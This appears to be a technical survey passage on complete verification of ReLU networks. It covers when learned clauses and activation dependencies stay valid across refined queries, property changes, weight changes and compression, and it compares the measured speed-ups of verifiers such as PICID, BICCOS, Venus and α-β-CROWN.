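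BICCOS does not separate cuts that depend on the property from cuts that don't. It counts a branch as refuted when the bound proves the property there, so its cuts generally depend on the property. PICID could label each clause as one kind or the other, because it already traces every bound to its source.

Davis and Wu describe their lemmas as facts about a network and an input region, independent of the query. This is true of implications derived from the region alone, but they also add vivified clauses to the same SAT formula, and anything the solver derives from a property-dependent clause may depend on the property too. All these clauses are safe to use within the current query. To reuse only the property-independent ones in other queries, the verifier would have to track what each clause depends on.

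### Learning after a failure or before the search

Davis and Wu call clause learning reactive and probing proactive. A reactive verifier learns a clause only after refuting a branch, so learned clauses can't help with the first refutation. But a clause can involve any number of neurons, and it concerns a combination that the search reached. Probing runs before the first split and covers every unstable neuron, including many that the search may never split, but it finds only relations between two states.

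In the example, probing could have avoided the four splits. If the verifier fixes neuron 2 as inactive and includes the output condition, then h₁ and h₂ are zero and h₄ is at most 1. Reaching 1.2 then requires h₃ to be at least 0.2, so neuron 3 is active. The verifier thus learns the two-state clause before the search begins. A probe that ignored the output condition would not find this clause, because x₃ is independent of x₁ and x₂.

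The search can also learn a clause without refuting a branch. In the example of three neurons that are never all active, fixing the first two as active forces the third to be inactive, and PICID must then give the SAT solver a reason for this state. It traces the bound that forced the state back to the two splits, as it would after a refutation, and obtains the clause "at least one of the three is inactive".

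Davis and Wu's verifier uses both approaches in a loop. When it shortens a clause to a single state, it runs another round of probing. The new implications may depend on the property even if the probes ignore the output condition, because the fixed state may have come from a refutation that used that condition.

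## Which dependencies stay valid when the region, the property or the weights change?

A verifier can carry a clause over to a new query if every fact used in the clause's proof still holds there. The proof always uses weights and biases. It may also use the limits on the input, the forbidden-output condition and the splits that the search had made. Examples from earlier sections cover the four cases:

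| The proof uses | Example | The clause stays valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases only | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5: neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is | any region and any property |
| Also the input region | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, inputs in [−1, 1]: never both active | any region inside the old one, and any property |
| Also the forbidden outputs | the four-input network with y ≥ 1.2 forbidden: neuron 2 or neuron 3 is active | any region inside the old one, if the new forbidden outputs are among the old ones |
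| Also earlier splits | pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1, with neuron 1 fixed as active: neuron 3 is inactive whenever neuron 2 is active | subproblems with the same splits |

As before, a verifier can remove the dependence on earlier splits by adding them to the clause.

A clause can also stay valid when the weights change. If its proof does not use the output condition, the proof depends only on the weights that feed into the clause's neurons, directly or through earlier layers. The clause therefore stays valid if only the layers after those neurons are retrained.

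### When one query refines another

Elsaleh and colleagues define a refinement of a query as a second query about the same network whose input region and set of forbidden outputs are each contained in the original's. They prove that every clause that is valid for a query is also valid for its refinements. Any counterexample to the refinement is also a counterexample to the original query, with the same activation states, so it satisfies every clause that is valid for the original.

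Enlarging the region can make a dependency invalid. The two neurons that are never both active in [−1, 1] both have pre-activation 0.5 at the input (2, 0), so their dependency fails if the box grows to [−2, 2].

The proof of a dependency can show how far the region can grow while the dependency stays valid. Here the proof uses only the limit x₁ ≤ 1.5. A verifier that stores the sum z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 3 with the clause can therefore reuse the clause in any region where x₁ ≤ 1.5, whatever the range of x₂.

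A clause that depends on the output condition can become invalid when that condition changes, even if the region shrinks. In the four-input network, suppose a new query confines x₁, x₂ and x₃ to [−1, −0.5] and forbids y ≥ 0.9 instead of y ≥ 1.2. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are now always inactive, and y reaches 1 at x₄ = 1, so the property is false. But the old clause requires neuron 2 or neuron 3 to be active, which excludes every input in the region, so a verifier that kept the clause would accept the false property.

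The same rule applies to the labels of a classifier. To prove that a digit classifier is robust, a verifier can run one query covering all nine wrong labels or a separate query for each. Clauses from the joint query are valid in every single-label query, because each of those forbids fewer outputs. Clauses from one single-label query are safe to reuse in another only if their proofs do not use the output condition.

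If a query has no counterexample, its refinements have none either, so the verifier can skip them. Inherited clauses are therefore useful only when the earlier query ended in a counterexample or a timeout. Even then, they may become redundant if the smaller region makes their neurons stable.

### Three tasks that produce refinements

Elsaleh and colleagues added clause reuse to Marabou. Their verifier records the splits on each refuted branch as a clause and keeps the clauses after the query ends. When a later query refines earlier ones, the verifier loads their clauses. After each bound computation, a SAT solver uses these clauses to prune the subproblem or fix further neurons. The verifier was compared with a baseline without reuse on three tasks. In all three, only the input region changes.

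The **robustness radius** is the largest δ for which a classifier keeps its answer. The verifier finds it to within 0.001 by binary search, and each query reuses clauses only from queries with a larger δ. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the verifier found the radius for 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the baseline.

**Input splitting.** If a query times out, the verifier halves the widest input range and tries each half separately, reusing the clauses from the failed attempt. The queries came from training a function that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. The first attempt had a limit of 5 seconds, each further split raised the limit by half, and the whole task had a limit of 20 minutes. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded the 189 of 680 queries that needed no splitting. The verifier solved all 491 remaining queries,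 and the baseline solved 489.

A search for sufficient features explains a classification by finding a small set of input features that guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. The procedure frees groups of features and checks whether the classification can change. If it can, or if the verifier runs out of time, the procedure fixes some of those features again, which shrinks the region. If the verifier proves that the classification cannot change, the procedure frees other features, and the new region is not inside the one just checked, so clauses from that query cannot be reused. On a traffic-sign classifier, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable clauses, and the results cover those 70.

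The table gives averages per task:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded | Prunings and forced states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Sufficient features | 848.52 features | 844.21 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The speed-up was 1.35-fold for the robustness radius and 1.92-fold for input splitting. Including the 189 easy queries would lower the second figure at worst to about 1.88, because each took at most 5 seconds. The explanations shrank by only 0.5 percent, but after about the first 20 seconds the verifier with reuse tended to reach an explanation of a given size sooner.

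Inherited clauses rarely had any effect, but a single pruning near the top of the search can remove a large subtree, which may account for the time saved. The new implementation also keeps the encoded network in memory between queries. If the baseline re-encoded it for each query, some of the speed-up came from this rather than from the clauses.

Shorter clauses would apply more often. Elsaleh and colleagues record every split on a refuted branch, including unnecessary ones, and leave shortening the clauses to future work. One way to shorten them would be vivification, which Davis and Wu use within a single query.

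### Whether lemmas from probing depend on the property

Davis and Wu suggest carrying their implication graph from query to query as well, because they regard its lemmas as independent of the query. But their proofs show only that each lemma holds at every point that satisfies the original query, including its output condition, so a lemma could depend on the property.

In Marabou, each probe runs a linear-programming check for contradictions that most likely includes the output condition, although confirming this would require checking the code. Elsaleh and colleagues describe Marabou as holding the input and output constraints together in the solver. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, on which Davis and Wu build, simulates splits in the running solver and then restores its state. Davis and Wu do not mention removing the output condition before the check.

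A dependency derived using the output condition may not hold when the property changes. In the network from Duong and colleagues, z₃ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and z₄ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the output is h₄ − h₃ − 1, and the property forbids positive outputs. Any counterexample would need neuron 4 to be active, so a probe whose check includes the output condition records "neuron 4 is active" as a unit lemma.

Suppose a second query restricts x₁ to [−1, 0] and x₂ to [−2, 0] and requires the output to be at least −1.5. This region is inside the old one, but neuron 4 is inactive throughout it. If the verifier reused the old lemma, it would rule out every input in the region and accept any property, including this one, which is false because the output at (0, 0) is −2.

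The graph is still safe to reuse in refinements because the theorem covers clauses that depend on the output condition. For a different property, the verifier could build a separate graph from probes that omit the output condition, though it would find fewer lemmas. It could also track which lemmas and learned clauses depend on the condition and reuse only those that don't.

### Small changes to the weights

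Refinement requires the network to stay the same. If the weights change, even a dependency that holds for every input can fail.

Finkel and colleagues call a network pattern-stable if no sufficiently small change to its weights adds or removes an activation pattern, counting only patterns that occur throughout an input region with positive volume. They prove that networks without biases are pattern-stable for all weights except a set of zero volume, whatever the number and width of the layers.

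For a single hidden layer, they give an exact condition. If r is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons, every group of r weight vectors must be linearly independent. The proof has two parts:

- **Patterns that occur persist.** Each one has an input where no pre-activation is zero, and a small enough change to the weights does not alter any of the signs there.
- **Impossible patterns stay impossible.** Each one has a certificate of the kind described earlier, a weighted sum of weight vectors that cancels. Under the independence condition, the smallest such certificate involves exactly one more neuron than there are inputs. Its multipliers are positive and vary continuously with the weights, so they remain positive after a small change.

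In the first layer, the theorem covers only dependencies among three or more neurons. With two or more inputs and no biases, a dependency between two first-layer neurons requires parallel weight vectors, which violate the independence condition. For example, neurons with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are never both active. If the second neuron's weights become (−0.99, 1.01), both neurons are active at the input (1.005, 0.995), where each pre-activation is 0.01. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can also break the dependency.

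The theorem also doesn't specify how small a "sufficiently small" change must be. Finkel and colleagues derive an explicit margin for networks with one hidden layer, but it guarantees only that existing patterns persist. A verifier that reuses clauses needs impossible patterns to remain impossible, and the proof of that part uses continuity and gives no margin. Finkel and colleagues expect similar results for networks with biases but leave them to future work.

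It can be easy to compute how much the weights and biases can change without breaking a single dependency. In the small network, z₂ − z₁ is always 1, so neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is. If the inputs lie in [−1, 1] and no weight or bias changes by more than ε, each pre-activation changes by at most 3ε and their difference by at most 6ε. The dependency therefore holds for any ε up to 1/6. There is no such margin over the whole plane. For example, if neuron 2's first weight rises from 1 to 1.01, neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive at (−110, 110.55). Restricting the input can thus make a dependency more robust to changes in the weights.

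The domination test for later layers gives a margin too. In the earlier example, zⱼ − zᵢ was 2h₁ + h₂ + 1. If no weight or bias of either neuron changes by more than 0.5, the two coefficients and the constant stay nonnegative, so j is still active whenever i is. Earlier layers can change by any amount, because the test requires only that their outputs be nonnegative.

### Compressed networks

Engineers often change a network after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights (quantisation) or deleting connections or neurons (pruning). A verifier can use the old results to guide the new search without assuming that any old clause is still valid. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks (2023)* starts from the old search tree and adjusts the rule for choosing splits according to how well each split worked before. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample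 Potentiality* describes reuse of the splitting history as the state of the art. An invalid clause can make the proof wrong, but a badly chosen tree only wastes time, because its splits still cover every input and the verifier checks each part again.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) rechecks clauses before reusing them on a compressed network. When the verifier refutes a branch in the original network, it removes unnecessary activation states until the conflicting combination is minimal. It then tests whether each combination is still impossible in the compressed network. If it cannot prove this at once, it searches the subproblem with those states fixed. Fixing several states usually makes each test much easier than the full query.

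Researchers quantised the 45 aircraft networks and checked two properties. In 17.4 percent of cases, every combination of ReLU states that had been ruled out for the original network was still impossible after quantisation. In each of the remaining cases, at least 90 percent of the combinations were still impossible, but reusing the old clauses without checking them would have included at least one invalid clause.

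Pruning invalidated more of the old combinations. Li and Li removed 20 percent of the connections from eight small digit classifiers. At least 80 percent of the old combinations stayed valid in 47.2 percent of cases, but at most 20 percent did in 16.7 percent of cases.

The average speed-up was 14.1-fold after quantisation and 9.2-fold after pruning, although the method was much slower than the baseline in three of the pruning cases. The baseline was Li and Li's own solver, which combines a SAT solver with ordinary linear programming, so these figures do not show that the method beats a modern verifier. Li and Li acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory.

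A group at POSTECH in South Korea is building a database of clauses for use with different verifiers. The group's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes how the system extracts clauses from refuted branches and generalises them by dropping unnecessary states or widening the input range, as in the earlier example where x₂ did not matter. The experimental results are preliminary because they come from workshop slides, not a full paper.

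The slides *Incremental NN Verification with Implementation-Agnostic Activation Property DB* (Chae, 2026) report tests on networks with slightly altered weights. For two properties of the aircraft networks, stored clauses reduced the number of search states by 46 and 50 percent but the running time by only 13 and 16 percent. On an image classifier, they cut α-β-CROWN's verification time by 70 percent, from 49.8 to 14.99, but checking that the clauses were still valid took another 88.17, so the total time roughly doubled. If the clauses saved as much time in later queries on the same altered network, the total saving would exceed the checking time by the third run. Chae lists spreading the checking time over several runs as ongoing work.

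## How much verification time do dependencies save?

In the test that best isolates their effect so far, dependencies cut a verifier's running time by about 30 percent on one digit classifier. Many published speed-ups are far larger, but they usually come from comparing whole tools, which differ in much more than their use of dependencies.

### Venus and its rivals

In 2020, Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with Marabou and two other verifiers: NSVerify, which passes the mixed-integer encoding to a solver, and Neurify, which relies on symbolic bounds and splitting. Each query had a limit of one hour. The table gives the number of queries solved and the total time:

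| Queries | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on digits | 100 in 5,953 s | 95 in 26,907 s | 65 in 126,007 s | none |
| 100 on small photographs | 100 in 857 s | 100 in 6,899 s | 76 in 87,178 s | none |
| 172 on the aircraft networks | 170 in 19,643 s | 6 | 167 in 23,629 s | 156 in 140,917 s |

By these totals, Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify on digits and 102 times faster on photographs. Timeouts account for almost all of the difference. Neurify ran out of memory on 35 digit queries, and Botoeva and colleagues counted each as a full hour, which adds up to 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds. Neurify solved the other 65 queries in a total of 7 seconds. On the digit queries that Venus, Neurify and NSVerify all solved, Neurify averaged 0.11 seconds and Venus averaged 9.10.

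Venus ran with its dependency analyser turned off on the aircraft networks, so those results don't measure how much time dependencies save. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input ranges works well.

Venus was 4.5 times faster on digits and 8 times faster on photographs than NSVerify, the rival closest to it in design. But Venus adds ideal cuts, symbolic bounds and input splitting as well as dependency cuts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependencies either.

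### Switching dependencies on and off

Botoeva and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that switches parts of a tool on and off. It used the digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, 100 images and pixel changes of up to 0.05. Every version solved the same 97 images, and the averages cover only those:

| Version | Solved | Average on shared images | Total, with timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
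| Big-M encoding only | 98 | 38.15 s | 13,555 s |
| Input splitting | 98 | 42.58 s | 11,410 s |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 36.02 s | 6,778 s |
| Input splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 36.75 s | 8,278 s |
| Dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.06 s | 8,561 s |
| Dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.03 s | 10,427 s |
| Both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.81 s | 9,729 s |
| Everything | 100 | 26.52 s | 5,953 s |

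Dependencies alone lowered the average time by 32 percent, from 38.15 to 25.81 seconds. Ideal cuts, which tighten the relaxation of one neuron at a time, lowered it by only 6 percent, but they helped more on the hardest images, solving two that the plain encoding did not.

Dependencies also save time when added to a stronger version of the tool, which already uses input splitting and ideal cuts. In the table, adding them to get the full tool reduced the total time from 8,278 to 5,953 seconds, or by 28 percent. Both versions solved all 100 images, so the totals cover the same work. Three hard images account for more than half of the saving, but the average time on the other 97 also fell by 28 percent.

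The saving depends on how often Venus runs the analysis. In a separate test on 100 images of digits, the best rate was about once every 4,000 to 7,000 solver callbacks. At higher rates the analysis takes more time than its cuts save, and at lower rates Venus misses useful cuts. If the ablation used the best rate, an untuned Venus would save less time than it did in the ablation.

Verification time also depends on the size of the pixel changes. Venus was slowest for changes between 0.05 and 0.07, where the bounds are already loose but counterexamples are not yet common. The ablation therefore tested dependencies on fairly hard queries, but on only one network.

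### Why average times can mislead

When a verifier improves, it usually starts to solve harder queries, which raise its average time. On the aircraft networks, Marabou proved 82 properties in an average of 522 seconds, while PICID, which adds clause learning to Marabou, proved 95 in an average of 631. But on the queries that every tool in the comparison solved, PICID averaged 226 seconds and Marabou still averaged 522.

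Isac and colleagues therefore report averages on shared queries as well. Here both tools write proofs in the same standard format, and the arrows run from Marabou to PICID:

| Benchmark | Properties proved | Average on shared proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (180 queries) | 82 → 95 | 522 s → 226 s |
| Cersyve, networks for control (20) | 7 → 8 | 174 s → 64 s |
| SafeNLP, text classifiers (1,080) | 202 → 246 | 94 s → 19 s |
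| Digit classifiers (540) | 165 → 209 | 343 s → 75 s |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on these proofs. It was 1.6 to 3.9 times faster than a baseline that uses Marabou's own proof format, which takes less time to write. Comparing times only on shared queries leaves out the queries that only the better tool can solve.

Learned clauses may not explain the whole speed-up. PICID also uses a modern SAT solver to control the search and changes the rule for choosing which neuron to split. Isac and colleagues did not test these changes separately. On one Cersyve query, PICID reported a property as proved although Marabou had found a counterexample. The likely cause is rounding error, and PICID's proof had gaps at the doubtful steps.

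The comparison with NeuralSAT suggests that fast bounds can matter more than how a verifier learns clauses. NeuralSAT also learns clauses, but it uses the fast bounding methods that PICID leaves out. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the aircraft properties and averaged 49 seconds on the shared ones.

### What probing adds to learned clauses

Davis and Wu started from recent versions of Marabou and α-β-CROWN that already learned clauses or cuts, through PICID and BICCOS. Their results therefore show what probing, the implication graph and shorter clauses add on top. In Marabou, each query had a limit of 20 minutes:

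| Benchmark | Version | Proved | Counter-examples | Timeouts | Average proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | PICID | 99 | 24 | 40 | 142.2 s | 17.6 h |
| | with probing | 124 | 24 | 15 | 75.6 s | 8.4 h |
| Digits | PICID | 102 | 27 | 122 | 12.8 s | 42.3 h |
| | with probing | 137 | 29 | 85 | 37.7 s | 31.3 h |
| SafeNLP | PICID | 242 | 596 | 238 | 42.5 s | 82.4 h |
| | with probing | 266 | 575 | 235 | 25.9 s | 80.5 h |

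Total verification time fell by 52 percent on the aircraft networks, 26 percent on digits and 2 percent on SafeNLP. The totals are calculated from the published counts and averages, with each timeout counted as 20 minutes. They are easier to compare than the average proof times because they cover every query in both versions. The percentages depend on the time limit, since a longer limit would make each timeout count for more.

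Probing led to 35 more proofs on digits, and the average proof time nearly tripled. If the original 102 proofs took as long as before, the 35 new ones would have averaged about 110 seconds, which could explain the whole increase. But some easy queries probably became slower, since the median probing time was 38 seconds, three times PICID's average proof time.

On the aircraft networks, the average time fell even though Marabou proved 25 more properties. The 99 original proofs took about 14,080 seconds in total, and the 124 later ones took about 9,370. If the 124 properties include the original 99, proving those 99 took at least a third less time than before.

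Probing took 2.6 percent of the running time on the aircraft networks, 19.2 percent on digits and less than 0.1 percent on SafeNLP. On digits, a few large queries account for much of the probing time, and the slowest took 492 seconds.

The gains in α-β-CROWN were smaller. The table covers three classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR dataset and a set of larger networks for TinyImageNet, with 200 queries each:

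| Benchmark | Proved | Average proof | Average subproblems | Share of time spent probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 5.1 s → 4.3 s | 2,447 → 1,583 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 13.3 s → 10.1 s | 4,434 → 2,713 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 17.9 s → 16.1 s | 9,096 → 2,652 | 2.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 31.0 s → 30.0 s | 1,684 → 1,763 | 6.0% |

Total time fell by 6 to 14 percent with timeouts counted in full. The effect is small partly because many queries never reach the search. On CNN-A-Adv, an attack found all 100 counterexamples and the initial bounds settled most of the remaining queries, so the new methods ran on only 27 of the 200.

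Some of the differences in time may be noise. On TinyImageNet, the average time to find a counterexample fell from 2.4 to 1.0 seconds, although the attack finds all of them without probing, before the search begins. The average proof time there fell by only 1 second.

Reducing the number of subproblems doesn't always shorten the running time much. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell by 71 percent, but the average proof time fell by only 10 percent. α-β-CROWN bounds many subproblems at once on a GPU, so removing some of them from a batch may save little time.

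### Which part of the method does the work?

Davis and Wu also counted how often each part of their method succeeded: the SAT solver's check of each subproblem against the implication graph (logical closure), the hull bounds from each pair of probes, and vivification (clause shortening). The figures are averages over the queries on which each part ran:

| Benchmark | Subproblems pruned by logical closure | Bounds tightened by hulls | Clauses shortened |
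|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft | 8.0 of 729 | 733, from 182 neurons | 17.7 of 18.5 |
| Marabou, digits | 6.7 of 854 | 1,022, from 353 neurons | 14.4 of 15.5 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 1.5 of 211 | 3.0, from 105 neurons | 26.3 of 27.3 |
| α-β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 46.6 of 796 | 214, from 863 neurons | 81.1 of 364 |
| α-β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 63.5 of 1,673 | 321, from 1,239 neurons | 85.9 of 293 |
| α-β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 88.5 of 5,279 | 721, from 2,286 neurons | 50.5 of 325 |
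| α-β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 69.4 of 1,040 | 590, from 1,700 neurons | 128.1 of 271 |

Logical closure pruned about 1 percent of the subproblems it checked in Marabou and 2 to 7 percent in α-β-CROWN. But the checks take very little time, and pruning a single subproblem early can save a lot of work. These counts leave out subproblems that the graph did not prune but in which it fixed more neurons.

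Clause shortening nearly always succeeded in Marabou, but it ran on few queries. It ran on only 16 digit queries, while probing ran on 160. Marabou proved 35 more digit properties with the new methods, so at least 19 of the new proofs did not use clause shortening.

Hull bounds are the most likely explanation for many of those 19. The digit proofs needed only 13 subproblems on average, so clauses and implications had little to prune, while probing each neuron tightened about three bounds. Hull bounds come from the same probes as dependencies, but they aren't dependencies themselves, because each one limits the value of a single neuron and doesn't link the states of two. Some of the time saved therefore comes from probing rather than from dependencies.

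Separating the two would require running the verifier on the same queries with hull bounds alone, with the implication graph alone, and with clause shortening alone. Davis and Wu did not run this ablation. Repeating each run would also show how much the times vary by chance.

The closest evidence comes from *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, which tested Marabou with and without using hull bounds to fix neuron states. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, both versions solved 80 queries, and fixing states lowered the average time from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds. On NAP, a benchmark built from neuron activation patterns, both versions solved 47 queries, and fixing states saved no time. The verifier probed only 10 neurons at a time near the top of the search, so probing every neuron could have a larger effect.

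### BICCOS on large networks

BICCOS has a more informative ablation. Zhou and colleagues compared α-β-CROWN without cuts, with generic cuts from an integer-programming solver, with BICCOS cuts alone, and with a setting that chooses automatically which methods to combine. The table gives the percentage of queries proved for six of their ten benchmarks. The upper limit is the percentage for which an attack found no counterexample:

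| Benchmark | No cuts | Generic cuts | BICCOS alone | Automatic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

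Across all ten benchmarks, BICCOS alone raised the share of proved queries by 1.5 to 6.7 percentage points. On the digit classifier, it proved every query for which the attack had found no counterexample.

Generic cuts did better on the oval22 benchmark but didn't help on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, where the networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. In tests on networks of this kind, the integer-programming solver CPLEX could not finish the first linear program within 200 seconds. BICCOS gets its cuts from the search, so it still found about 130 cuts per hard query.

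The evidence for growing several search trees at the start is weaker. Without generic cuts, adding the trees to BICCOS raised the result on CNN-B-Adv only from 52.0 to 52.5 percent. On oval22, adding them lowered the result from 73.3 to 70.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues state that this step improves results significantly and cite 54.5 percent on CNN-B-Adv, but that figure comes from the automatic setting, which can also add generic cuts.

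BICCOS takes 2 to 10 seconds to grow several trees and, on hard queries, a total of 3 to 20 seconds to shorten cuts. This overhead can make easy queries slower, and with a short time limit the cuts may not save as much time as they take to produce.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave the BICCOS cuts to an ordinary mixed-integer solver and compared that solver with Venus2. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also divided each query into easier parts. But BICCOS has to run first to find the cuts, so the result is better evidence of the cuts' strength than of the total time saved.

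### DeepCDCL and dependency-based branching

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each 20 threads. On what appear to be the aircraft networks, DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties and found 2 more counterexamples. On 470 digit queries for networks with up to 1,536 neurons, it proved 4 more properties and found 6 fewer counterexamples.

DeepCDCL's large gain on the aircraft networks may come from features other than clauses. It also splits the input ranges a limited number of times and uses simpler data structures than Marabou. Liu and colleagues note that input splitting helps most when there are few inputs, as in the aircraft networks, but they report no ablation. Their largest speed-ups, 205-fold in the first set and 1,478-fold on digits, are for single queries.

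*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* reports a 145 percent performance gain for Venus2 over the best complete verifiers of its time on the fully connected ReLU networks from the 2020 verification competition. If this refers to speed, Venus2 was about 2.5 times as fast. Like the first Venus results, this compares whole tools, so the gain may not come from dependencies alone. In the earlier, more specific comparison, Venus2's average time was 45 percent lower when it chose neurons by their dependencies than when it chose them at random.

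### Finding counterexamples

Dependencies and clauses rule out parts of the search space that contain no counterexample. This always helps a proof, which has to cover every part. But a verifier looking for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one, so the order of the search matters more.

The results for counterexamples are mixed. Marabou found 575 counterexamples on SafeNLP with probing and 596 without it. On the aircraft networks, it found 24 in both cases, but the average time rose from 53 to 116 seconds with probing. PICID found 42 more counterexamples than Marabou on SafeNLP but 11 fewer on digits.

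Davis and Wu attribute the loss on SafeNLP to chance, because their method changes the order in which Marabou explores subproblems. Liu and colleagues give a more specific reason for DeepCDCL's losses. Once one of its threads enters a part of the search without a counterexample, it stays there until it has refuted that part, while Marabou's threads spread out more. α-β-CROWN largely avoids the problem by running an attack before the search.

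### What the leading verifiers use

α-β-CROWN won the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and BICCOS is part of it. Marabou, which came second in 2023, now has clause learning through PICID. Forbidden combinations learned during the search are therefore established in both tools, whereas the implication graph from probing is a 2026 addition.

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons, and the largest network in the original Venus experiments had 2,048. α-β-CROWN has used both BICCOS and probing on much larger networks, with up to 31.6 million parameters.

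Cuts explain only a small part of α-β-CROWN's lead. On the 2024 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, it proved 119 properties without cuts and 125 with BICCOS cuts, while another entrant, PyRAT, proved 68. On TinyImageNet, it proved 135 without cuts and 140 with them, while PyRAT proved 49. PyRAT ran on different hardware, but α-β-CROWN would probably have led by a wide margin even without cuts, largely because it computes bounds quickly on GPUs.
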